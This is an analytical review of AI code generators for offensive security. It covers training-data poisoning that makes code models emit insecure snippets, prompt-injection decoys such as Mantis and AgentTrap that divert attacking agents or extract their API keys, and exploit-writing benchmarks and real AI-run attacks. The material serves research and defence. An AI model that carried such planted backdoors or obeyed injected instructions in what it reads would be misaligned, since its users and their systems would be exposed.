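Data poisoning, or planting harmful examples in a model's training data, doesn't require access to the user's requests. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tested it on general Python generators built from the same three models as the rewording experiments. In their scenario, a developer downloads a public dataset for fine-tuning, unaware that an adversary has replaced some of its snippets with insecure ones that do the same job and left their descriptions unchanged. The fine-tuned model then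 tends to write the insecure version when a user's request resembles one of those snippets' descriptions, but behaves normally on other requests.

In one of the researchers' examples, changing just two words turns off the check that a server is what it claims to be. The equivalent for an attack-code generator might be a training example that pairs "zero out the EAX register" with `xor ebx, ebx`, so that a penetration tester's payload fails for no obvious reason.

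The researchers poisoned 5 to 40 examples, or 0.7 to 5.8 percent of the data, with one of three groups of security flaws at a time. Without poisoning, no model wrote insecure code for any of the test descriptions.

| Model | Insecure answers with 20 poisoned examples (2.9%) | Average over all amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 6–9% | 9.9% |
| CodeBERT | 12–33% | 24.2% |
| CodeT5+ | 33–41% | 37.4% |

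With larger amounts of poison, the highest rate was 81 percent. These figures apply only to requests like the poisoned ones, because the researchers chose all 100 test descriptions to resemble them. Each group of flaws had 33 or 34 descriptions, so 41 percent means 14 insecure answers out of 34.

The models that were better at generating code were also easier to poison. Seq2Seq's output had little in common with the reference code even before the attack, and a model that has trouble reproducing secure snippets will have the same trouble with insecure ones. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the greater susceptibility of CodeBERT and CodeT5+ to their pre-training, which makes them better at generating both secure and insecure code.

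They also conclude that the attack is hard to detect in these two models, because poisoning did not significantly change how closely the generated code matched the reference. The average edit-distance score went from 46.0 to 46.6 percent for CodeBERT and from 48.2 to 47.6 percent for CodeT5+. But changing two words barely affects this score, so it could hardly have revealed the poison. The result shows that a developer who relied on edit distance would not notice the attack, though it is weaker evidence that the code was otherwise as correct as before.

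The first proposed defence is to take training data from trustworthy sources. Developers could also look for training examples that produce unusual patterns inside the model, or search for descriptions that lead it to write vulnerable code. If they suspect a model was trained on poisoned data, they could train it further on reliable data to weaken the effect, or remove parts of the network that are normally inactive. The study didn't test any of these defences. Tools that scan code for known flaws are little help, because they need complete programs and the datasets consist mostly of fragments. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) has since proposed another poisoning attack and a plan for evaluating it on state-of-the-art models.

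No experiment here shows how much poisoned data it would take to make an attack-code generator misbehave. At the same 2.9 percent rate, about 137 of the 4,720 training pairs used in the rewording experiments would be poisoned. But the Python dataset had a fixed size, so the results can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters more.

### Text that defenders plant for attacking agents

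Defenders can use the same weakness against intruders. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop of planning, acting and reading the result. When it attacks a computer, much of what it reads comes from that computer, so the owner can plant instructions there. This is a form of prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system called Mantis on this idea. It works as follows:

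1. Mantis runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses alongside the real ones.
2. It waits until a visitor breaks into a decoy. This confirms hostile intent and also leaves an agent committed to that line of attack.
3. The decoy then returns text that ordinary displays hide from human visitors. The text presents the defender's instruction as the next step of the attack.
4. An agent that obeys either wanders through an endless fake file system, which runs up its costs, or gives the defender access to the attacker's own machine.

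Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that taking over the attacker's machine raises legal and ethical problems. They tested Mantis against three agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy practice machines as targets because an agent that can quickly find a real weakness is hard to distract. Mantis cut the agents' success rate from 89 percent (134 of 150 runs) to less than 3 percent, and had its intended effect in about 95 percent of runs.

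Mantis works only because the agent follows instructions in text it should not trust. Model developers are trying to fix this fault, since it also endangers honest users whose assistants read web pages and email. Training that protects those users also protects an intruder who runs the same model, which makes the intruder's attacks more likely to succeed. The Mantis researchers say the method's future depends on how long language models stay vulnerable to prompt injection.

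Later tests suggest that newer agents are harder to divert with fixed decoys. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried six common deception tactics, including planted instructions and fake credentials, on six recent models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested a decoy that adjusts its replies to the agent's behaviour and eventually asks for the secret key to the agent's own AI service. They ran eight agents with two models each, three times per combination. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 with AgentTrap. The share of otherwise successful attacks that a defence stops is

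$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate with the defence}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

The figure is about 97 percent for Mantis in 2024 and 17 percent for AgentTrap in 2026. Part of the difference may come from their designs, because Mantis plants hidden commands and AgentTrap prompts for a key. The targets also differed.

The results by model are clearer evidence of resistance. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without a defence and 16 of 18 with AgentTrap, and never revealed a key. According to Wang and colleagues, the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. All nine captured keys came from two agents running DeepSeek models, and the smaller model revealed its key twice as often as the larger one. Another agent, Strix, was safe because its tools ran in an isolated environment with no access to the key, so obeying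 the decoy would not have exposed it.

An agent that resists planted instructions can still be deceived. AgentSnare also includes decoys that grow as the agent explores them, such as a fake file that leads to a fake database. Across 60 pairings of a model and a web application, no agent compromised the real target in three attempts, and nearly 90 percent of the agents' reports of success relied on evidence from the decoy.

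*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that sends a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. In about half of the runs with this defence, the agent's attack worked on the copy and left the original untouched. The agent also reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy, so it was fooled even though it knew that traps were present.

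*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the creators of Mantis, reports that agents increasingly reject injected instructions and presents decoys that work without them. To obtain something valuable, the agent has to write a short text or name its model. The researchers use the answer to identify which of 15 models is behind the attack, and they were right about 90 percent of the time. Identifying the model doesn't by itself stop the attack.

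Decoys also have to be convincing and in the right place. Pasquini and colleagues cite one attacking agent that identified decoy systems in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed the warning signs, and in 19 percent when it didn't. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) raises the same concern about attackers that reason about deception before choosing a target.

Even a small model can ignore a decoy if a real weakness is easier to reach. Ghifiardi (2026) found in *Optional Traps* that one such agent went straight to a leaked key and never touched the decoys beside it. In a larger test with another small model, the agent stole records in all 20 sessions while the leak was open and in none after Ghifiardi closed it. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one prevented no more theft than closing the leak, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In a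 separate trial, a legitimate AI agent also took the fake key and lost its access.

### Which threats honest variation could reduce

Jailbreak prompts complete the list of threats, and Zhang and colleagues already described language models' vulnerability to them as well known in 2024.

Of all these threats, training on varied wording should help most against altered requests, because an adversary's synonyms and omissions overlap with those of honest users. After retraining, CodeT5+ lost about 8 percent of its earlier successes to synonyms, down from 42 percent. But those figures are for one random change per description. If an adversary made $k$ attempts, each with the same independent chance $f$ of breaking the code, the chance that at least one worked would be

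$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

With $f = 0.08$ and 20 attempts, this comes to about 81 percent. The real figure for random changes is probably lower, since some descriptions are fragile and others hold up under almost any wording. But an adversary who can see the results doesn't have to choose changes at random. Varied training lengthens the adversary's search but doesn't stop it, and it offers little protection against misleading comments or inserted code, which the altered examples don't contain.

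Augmentation could even make poisoning more effective. It changes the descriptions but keeps the snippets, so a poisoned pair for "zero out the EAX register" might gain a second version that begins with "clear" and has the same faulty code. If the software alters sound and poisoned pairs at the same rate, the share of poison stays the same, but the faulty code becomes attached to more phrasings of the request. Cotroneo and colleagues did not test this combination. Further training on trusted data could dilute the poison, but the benefit would come from the sound snippets, not the varied descriptions.

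Training a model on varied wording doesn't teach it to refuse requests or to judge which text to trust. An agent that can interpret more phrasings may also interpret a planted instruction better, so a defence like Mantis would probably work as well as before.

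## Tests of current models on complete attack programs

The experiments on wording and context scored generators on individual snippets, but a penetration tester needs programs that work from start to finish. In 2026, researchers ran AI-generated PowerShell code on test machines, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic found flaws in widely used systems and wrote working exploits for them. These tests measure what the models can do, so they are only indirect evidence of robustness to wording.

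### PowerShell that parses and runs

RedShell, which Bessa and colleagues built for penetration testers, generates short PowerShell commands, usually on a single line. The team doubled the 2024 dataset to about 2,260 samples and fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters. About 90 percent or more of the outputs parsed without error, and two of the models exceeded 95 percent. The outputs were on average just over 50 percent similar to the reference answers, measured by edit distance, so many could be wrong, or correct but written differently.

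To test whether RedShell's code worked, the researchers set up a Windows machine with known weaknesses and divided a simulated attack into ten steps. For each step, they asked RedShell for one piece of code and judged by hand whether it had the intended effect and followed normal penetration-testing practice. All of its answers followed normal practice and were about as effective as ChatGPT's, although some used outdated web addresses and options.

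Ten requests are too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers also planned the attack themselves and knew the weaknesses in advance, so the model only had to write ten separate snippets of code.

### Comparing what scripts do

In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues tested longer programs. The team, which included most of the researchers behind the 2024 PowerShell study, added 817 real malicious scripts of up to about 250 lines to that study's one-line commands, then fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

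They ran each generated script and its real counterpart in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that they reset to the same state each time. Monitoring software logged events such as a program starting or a file changing. They checked these events against 198 detection rules, each describing a pattern typical of intruders, and compared which rules the two scripts triggered. The 2024 study had compared the events directly.

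The main measure was the Jaccard index, the number of rules that both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one of them triggered:

$$J = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G \cup T|}$$

Here $G$ is the set of monitoring rules triggered by the generated script and $T$ the set triggered by the real one. Overlap is complete only when the two sets are identical. If an ordinary backup script triggers rules 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a generated version triggers rules 1, 2, 3 and 5, both scripts trigger three of the five rules, so the overlap is 60 percent.

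The best of the four models had a median overlap of 84.5 percent, and 48.4 percent of the scripts overlapped completely. Compressing this model to run on weaker hardware lowered that share to 35.9 percent. For the other three models, between 30.8 and 46.6 percent of the scripts overlapped completely.

Pianese and colleagues also cite high Dice coefficients as support, but these add no independent evidence because the Dice coefficient always equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index. It is higher than $J$ whenever the overlap is partial, and would be 75 percent in the backup example.

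Two programs can match in behaviour even when their text differs, because the monitoring software records only what a program does. Two PowerShell scripts, for example, can use different variable names, or different commands for the same job, and still make the same changes to a computer. Similarly, `mov eax, 0` and `xor eax, eax` both set EAX to 0.

The 48.4 percent figure doesn't mean that almost half of the generated programs were complete, working malware. Going by the sampling rates, about 113 of the 236 test items were one-line commands. Such a command may trigger only one rule, in which case a single match counts as complete overlap. The researchers also excluded 24 items whose real versions triggered no rule. A script can also match the rules without achieving its purpose, because two scripts that change different files can trigger the same rule.

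The researchers switched off the test machine's security tools, so the results don't show whether the scripts would get past them. High overlap means the generated scripts often triggered the same published detection rules as real malware, which helps defenders who rely on such rules.

The study also does not test varied wording. Its reviewers made all the descriptions follow one formal, imperative style, and the test descriptions came from the same collection as the training data, so a user who writes differently might get worse results.

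### The smallest models

Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, looked for the smallest model that can write a working attack program. They tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for the task. The models had to write two programs, each in Python and in Lua, a less common scripting language. The first program lists the contents of folders, which ordinary software also does routinely. The second is a backdoor, which gives an intruder continued access to a computer.

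The four models with fewer than 300 million parameters scored zero on both programs in both languages. The researchers tried adding worked examples to the prompt, telling the models to reason first, and doing both. None of these helped consistently, and the researchers conclude that changing the prompt alone can't overcome the limits of such small models.

The threshold applies to untuned models writing whole programs. After fine-tuning, CodeT5+, with only 220 million parameters, got 69 percent of assembly snippets right in the rewording experiments. The threshold also rises with the difficulty of the task. Given a basic request, a model with 360 million parameters sometimes wrote a working Python program to list the contents of a folder, but it never wrote a working backdoor.

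The content of the request mattered more than the prompting technique. The researchers compared a basic request with one that also outlined the program's steps and one that restricted which software libraries the model could use. The table shows the chance that at least one of five attempts at the Python folder-listing program worked.

| Parameters | Basic request | Steps outlined | Libraries restricted |
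|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 72% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 81% | 20% | 15% |
| 360 million | 54% | 0% | 15% |

Some of these figures varied widely between runs, and the differences between the three models on the basic request are not statistically significant. Outlining the steps had a clearer effect, making the largest model almost perfectly reliable but the two smaller ones much worse.

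Missing details reduced accuracy in the word-omission experiments, but a more complete request can also make a weak model fail, perhaps because the model can't follow all of it. Comparing longer requests with shorter ones does not test rewording, because the longer ones add information or restrictions.

### Exploits from the leading models

In the benchmark *ExploitGym*, an agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. Among leading commercial models, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (about 17 percent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13 percent). Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed stronger models.

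Models have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had described Claude's first Firefox exploits as crude because they worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections, most importantly its sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do.

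By October, that limitation no longer held. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed, most of them by combining several flaws. In one, a single visit to a web page in an unmodified copy of Chrome let the attack escape the browser's sandbox and run code on a Mac. The others affected Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and ranged from crashing a server to running commands on one without logging in.

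All five attacks were laboratory tests, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the companies or developers responsible before publishing. It says all the flaws have been patched, although The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) found no public record of the Android fix. Anthropic also says the work needed little human involvement after the initial prompts, but it doesn't break down what people did at each step. Outsiders can check many of the patches, but they can't check how independently the model worked or calculate a success rate from five successful attacks.

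OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November, describes a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that let someone who already has an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The agents try to reproduce each possible flaw in a sandbox, write exploits to show how serious the flaws are, and generate patches. People review the results before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers.

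The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) quotes the company's figures for one run in mid-October:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws identified | 2,308 | – |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploits that give full control | 948 | 55% |

The agents reproduced the flaws within 30 hours. The run cost about $1.2 million in model usage fees, or about $1,280 per working exploit, not counting the human reviewers' time. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 exploits of this kind from an earlier model.

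The 55 percent success rate isn't comparable with the 17 percent on *ExploitGym*. OpenAI's agents chose their own targets in one piece of software, while the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks from several kinds of program.

Translation models such as CodeBERT receive an English description of each snippet, whereas these agents receive a goal and decide what code to write. Because the person writes only a few sentences and the agent makes most of the detailed decisions, replacing a word with a synonym is less likely to spoil the result.

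### Whether running the code makes up for poor wording

An agent that runs its code can also find some of its own mistakes. A one-shot translator that writes an invalid instruction, such as the `mov ax, cl` in the augmentation experiments, has no chance to correct it. An agent could pass the instruction to an assembler, read the error message and write the correct `shr ax, cl` instead.

An assembler would catch only some of the failures. After word substitution, it would have reported errors in about a fifth of CodeBERT's wrong answers and nearly half of CodeT5+'s.

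The agent has to run the code and compare the result with the goal to catch the others. This suits exploits because their success is often easy to recognise. If the goal is full control of a test machine, the agent can check whether it has that control, however the user worded the request, and keep trying if it doesn't. But a model that misunderstands a word once will probably misunderstand it again, so the gain would depend on whether the feedback corrects the misunderstanding.

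Feedback is less useful when the request leaves the goal unclear. If an agent answers "zero out the register" by clearing EBX when the user meant EAX, the code will run without an error, and the agent's own test that EBX is zero will pass. The agent can discover the mistake only if something else depends on EAX, such as a later line of the program.

An agent can also find missing details in the surrounding code. *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, is a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws. It gives an agent a text description of a flaw and the source code of the affected program, and the agent has to write a test that reproduces the flaw. The agent can therefore look up a name that the description omits, which the models in the word-omission experiments could not do. VentureBeat reports scores of 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but these overall scores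 don't measure how much worse the agents would do if the descriptions were harder to understand.

Hortea and colleagues measured the effect of execution feedback on attack code. Their system returned error messages to the model and let it revise its program up to ten times. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved the most, while the smaller ones improved only slightly in Python and hardly at all in Lua. Feedback helped mainly when a model could already write a partly correct program, so it seems to build on a model's existing ability more than make up for a lack of it.

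That experiment varied the amount of guidance in the request, but it didn't test whether feedback recovers the accuracy lost to unfamiliar synonyms or missing words. So the claim that an agent can recover from a poorly worded request is an inference from how feedback works and from the results of capable agents. Researchers could test it directly by giving an agent the altered descriptions from the rewording experiments, with and without the ability to run its code, and comparing how many answers are correct.

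## Evidence from real attacks and the dispute over who benefits

A generator that can handle loosely worded requests is more useful to both penetration testers and criminals, for the same reasons. The researchers who build these tools argue that defenders need them. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends partly on what currently limits attackers, and security companies' reports provide only incomplete evidence on this.

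### The case for more reliable generators

Improta and colleagues argue that generators can bring earlier patches and, by handling the low-level code, free analysts to concentrate on strategy.

Pianese and colleagues add that defenders need to know what attackers could do with a model they trained themselves. A company can also use generated malware to rehearse an intrusion, with its staff imitating a known kind of attacker and checking whether their monitoring detects the attack.

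Testers have another reason to want reliable code, which is that they have to interpret failures. When an exploit fails, either the system is safe or the exploit is broken. Suppose a system has a certain flaw with probability $v$, and a generated exploit works on a flawed system with probability $r$. After one failed attempt, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{1-vr}$$

If $v$ is 50 percent and the exploit is 50 percent reliable, a failed test still leaves a 33 percent chance that the system is vulnerable. With a 90 percent reliable exploit, the chance drops to 9 percent. A criminal has less need to know why an attack failed and can move on to another target. But a tester can first try the exploit on a machine known to have the flaw, so reliable generation is not the only way to avoid false reassurance.

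### The case against

The study of reworded descriptions acknowledges that attackers can build generators too. The objection to making generators more robust is that a model that accepts vague requests can make up for a user's lack of skill. Someone who asks a model to "zero out the EAX register" already knows what a register is and which one to clear. If the model accepts "clear it" and works out the register from context, the user needs to know less. This saves an expert some typing, but it may let a beginner do something they couldn't do before.

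One reply is that a snippet generator leaves most of an attack to its user, who still has to find a flaw, decide what the payload should do and deliver it. An agent that takes a goal and plans the rest reduces the skill an attacker needs far more than training a snippet generator on synonyms does.

Publishing datasets raises a similar problem. Pianese and colleagues released a dataset that pairs malicious scripts with English descriptions, which they modelled on the prompts inside real malware that uses language models. Most of the scripts were already public, which weakens the objection to releasing them. But earlier teams had to write such descriptions by hand, so the release also saves work for anyone who wants to train a generator for crime.

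Much of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether unreliable code is what holds attackers back. If it is, a more robust generator removes their main obstacle. If their victims' defences mostly limit them, better code helps them less, and the benefits to testers matter more.

### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, covers 405 malware samples with some link to AI. The team gathered them from public repositories, published research and the company's own analysis service, then searched for them in records from customers' computers and found 12, or about 3 percent. The company says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The other samples were demonstrations of a technique, files that organisations had submitted to test their own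 defences, and conventional malware that used an AI product's name as bait.

The 3 percent figure is not a success rate for AI-written malware, because it depends on how many demonstrations people happened to publish and because the team's criteria were broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Many of the 393 missing samples never reached a customer because nobody meant to attack anyone with them, so their absence is weak evidence about whether faulty code stops real attackers.

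The 12 samples found are also a mixed group. Eight were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe a language model partly wrote. (The report's text gives seven, but its list has eight, which matches the total of 12.) FunkSec's developers built these versions within six days, a pace that Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI help. The most widespread sample, which appeared at more than 50 organisations, was a malicious recipe app that Unit 42 classes as AI-themed. Another sample was counted only because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

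The records have blind spots too:

- Those from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before the report came out, so they miss the attack agents of 2026.
- They cover only organisations that had bought the company's protection.
- The team searched for exact digital fingerprints, which change if a single byte of a file changes. Malware that a model rewrote for each victim would match none of them.

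Palo Alto Networks concludes that AI has made malware easier to create but has not helped attackers get it past defences. The security company Arctic Wolf seems to contradict this, reporting that 39 percent of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had no detections from signature-based antivirus software. But such software compares files with known malware, and new code has nothing to match. Palo Alto Networks credits its results largely to tools that watch what a program does. Both companies report that few samples have a known connection to real attacks, and Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4 percent of its samples to known targeted attacks.

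### Attacks that ran without a human operator

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents. Its central example is a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, exploit_agent continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers which flaw the developers fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. Unlike the 2008 research system that worked from patches, it then attacks computers whose owners have not yet installed the patch.

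Google believes this is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, though people built the system and supplied the access keys for the AI services it used. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. The stolen data shows that the operators broke into at least one system, but the server also held tools for guessing passwords and searching networks, so their success may not be entirely due to exploit_agent.

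Google sees a different part of the problem from Palo Alto Networks. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on break-in investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, on its Gemini models and on its own research. These sources can reveal a new method soon after attackers adopt it, but not what share of all attacks use it. Google also has no direct view of models that run on an attacker's own hardware, some of which Exploit_agent used alongside leading commercial models. Google's researchers could study Exploit_agent closely because its operators had left their server exposed, and more careful operators may have escaped notice.

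Otto also reports Google's count of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor knew of them. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise coincides with the spread of better AI, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, and August may have been an unusual month.

Palo Alto Networks and Google both sell security products, and each company's conclusion suits what it sells. Palo Alto Networks reports that existing defences, including its own, stop AI-linked malware. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the new attacks together with a Gemini-based defence product. The findings are still compatible, because Palo Alto Networks describes malware files up to mid-2025 and Google describes agents in late 2026.

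### Whether faulty code stops attackers

A criminal group's failed plan from early 2026 is the closest thing to an example of bad code protecting victims. The group used AI to write an exploit that bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, and intended to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the group's implementation probably interfered with the plan. It is unclear from this account whether the model or the criminals made the errors. Google also told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they patched it.

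Faulty exploits were still common in the autumn. On 21 October, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. But attackers can throw away the failures and copy whatever works. If 99 percent of 300 exploits were useless, three would still work, and one might be enough for all the attackers.

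In another campaign, Palo Alto Networks could study an attacker's agent, driven by a DeepSeek model, because the agent had accidentally made its own working files public. The agent downloaded published exploit code rather than writing every exploit itself. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that when an attack failed because the target had a different configuration, the agent researched other targets, chose one and obtained exploit code for it. When login checks blocked the agent, the human attacker took over with conventional methods.

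When an exploit failed in that campaign, the attacker lost one target, and authentication was the more serious obstacle. The agent's unreliability also helped defenders by exposing the operation. Attackers in general follow a similar pattern, according to John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. Matthews quotes him as observing that they still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but with much greater speed and scale. Published exploits already exist for many of those flaws.

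Malware can also avoid the problem of wording by using fixed prompts. Pianese and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, which they say others have attributed to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. It sends built-in prompts to a Qwen2.5-Coder model to get commands for exploring a Windows computer. The attackers can test those prompts beforehand and keep the ones that work, so they gain little from a model that also handles other phrasings. Exploit_agent depends even less on a user's wording because it starts from published patches.

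These cases suggest that bad code slows attackers but is seldom their main obstacle when they can choose among many victims. It probably matters more when they want to break into one particular organisation, or when no published exploit exists. The sample is also biased, because investigators are more likely to hear about attacks that made some progress than about those that failed at the start. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers' operations have benefited, but this is an expert's assumption, not a measurement. Nobody has compared similar attackers using more and less robust generators.

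### Licences and refusals

The simplest limit is a licence that forbids harmful use. One objection is that only honest researchers will obey it. Pianese and colleagues used a language model to help clean up disguised malware, but licensing restrictions prevented them from naming the model. They chose generators with permissive licences, and a criminal could do the same. A defender of licences can reply that they still give a company grounds to close an account or take action against a business that sells an attack service. That makes them more useful against organised resellers than against someone running a downloaded copy in private.

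Refusals take effect when a user makes a request, so they don't depend on finding the user afterwards. The main objection is that attackers can use other models. Pianese and colleagues warn that models with fewer than ten billion parameters, trained on consumer hardware, offer a way around the safeguards on commercial systems. Refusals also obstruct security testers, whose requests can look the same as a criminal's.

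The reply is that small private models are weaker, so pushing attackers towards them still reduces what attackers can do. The leading models' results in laboratory exploit tests support this. The design of exploit_agent does too, since its operators presumably wouldn't have paid for commercial models if local ones had done everything equally well. But the commercial models did at least part of the work, which shows that refusals are incomplete.

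### Vetted access

Companies can also offer their strongest attack capabilities only to approved defenders. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that Anthropic gave one model a limited release so that developers could fix long-standing flaws. OpenAI takes a related approach with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has looser restrictions for authorised security work.

This answers the complaint that refusals hurt testers, but only for testers the company approves. A large security firm can prove its identity and purpose more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone, though the volunteer may need the help more. Approved users can also lose their passwords or misuse their access. Supporters can reply that a company can monitor a few thousand known accounts far more closely than the general public, and can add volunteers through the projects they work on.

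The harder objection to a restricted release is that the head start it gives defenders ends when attackers obtain a comparable model. The head start helps only if developers write patches and users install them before then. Installing them is urgent because Exploit_agent can use each published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Withholding patches would still leave everyone exposed to attackers who find the flaws independently, so the head start is most valuable where updates install quickly and automatically.

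### Removing attack material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model can't count on refusals or vetting, because users can retrain a downloaded copy and run it unsupervised. The Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to limit its model's hacking ability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

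The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the new model still gained 48 points, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary skills, such as reading code and finding bugs, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at programming.

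Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so others can try to train the missing material back in. Experiments with attack-code generators suggest this doesn't require much data. CodeBERT learned assembly from scratch with fewer than 5,000 examples, and Pianese and colleagues' whole dataset has 1,944 examples.

A supporter of filtering can answer that writing snippets is much easier than carrying out a whole attack, and that a few thousand examples may not restore the broader ability. Retraining a very large model also takes money and expertise that many criminals lack. But one capable group could retrain the model and share the result. The Kimi scores can't settle this, because they measure the model as Moonshot released it, not after someone has tried to undo the filtering.

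### What withdrawing ARTEX achieved

ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework in which language models direct the attack. Its developer published the code on GitHub, where anyone could copy it. By early October 2026, security companies had linked ARTEX to intrusions by groups aligned with governments. On 8 October, the developer withdrew it and announced that it would become closed source. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published three weeks later, advised organisations on how to resist attackers who used ARTEX and similar frameworks.

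The withdrawal did not stop the tool from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the withdrawal. An English translation was on GitHub the same day the original disappeared, and users had copied the translation's repository more than 6,900 times by 24 November.

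The figures don't show that the withdrawal caused the growth that followed, though the article contrasts that growth with the developer's aim of slowing the tool. Fewer than ten new panels a week appeared in August. If June and July were equally quiet, around 700 of the 831 panels that predate the withdrawal must have appeared in the five or six weeks before it, which is already more than 100 a week. The rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week, as the tool was becoming better known. LeMagIT's *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (2026) dates the first wave of attacks with such frameworks to September, in Asia, and describes it as still spreading in December.

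The figure of 7,596 is a count of internet addresses, not new attackers. A panel that moved to a new server was counted twice, and many panels belonged to researchers and professional testers. Half of the panels were reachable for no more than about eight days. But the count leaves out operators who hid their panels.

The strongest objection to withdrawing a public tool is that the people most likely to misuse it can keep their copies, while defenders lose an official version to study. A developer can reply that withdrawal at least keeps future improvements out of the public version and leaves others to maintain the copies. That argument can't be checked against the data, which record how many panels were running but not how well each version worked. The data do show that other people were willing to take over distribution within a day.
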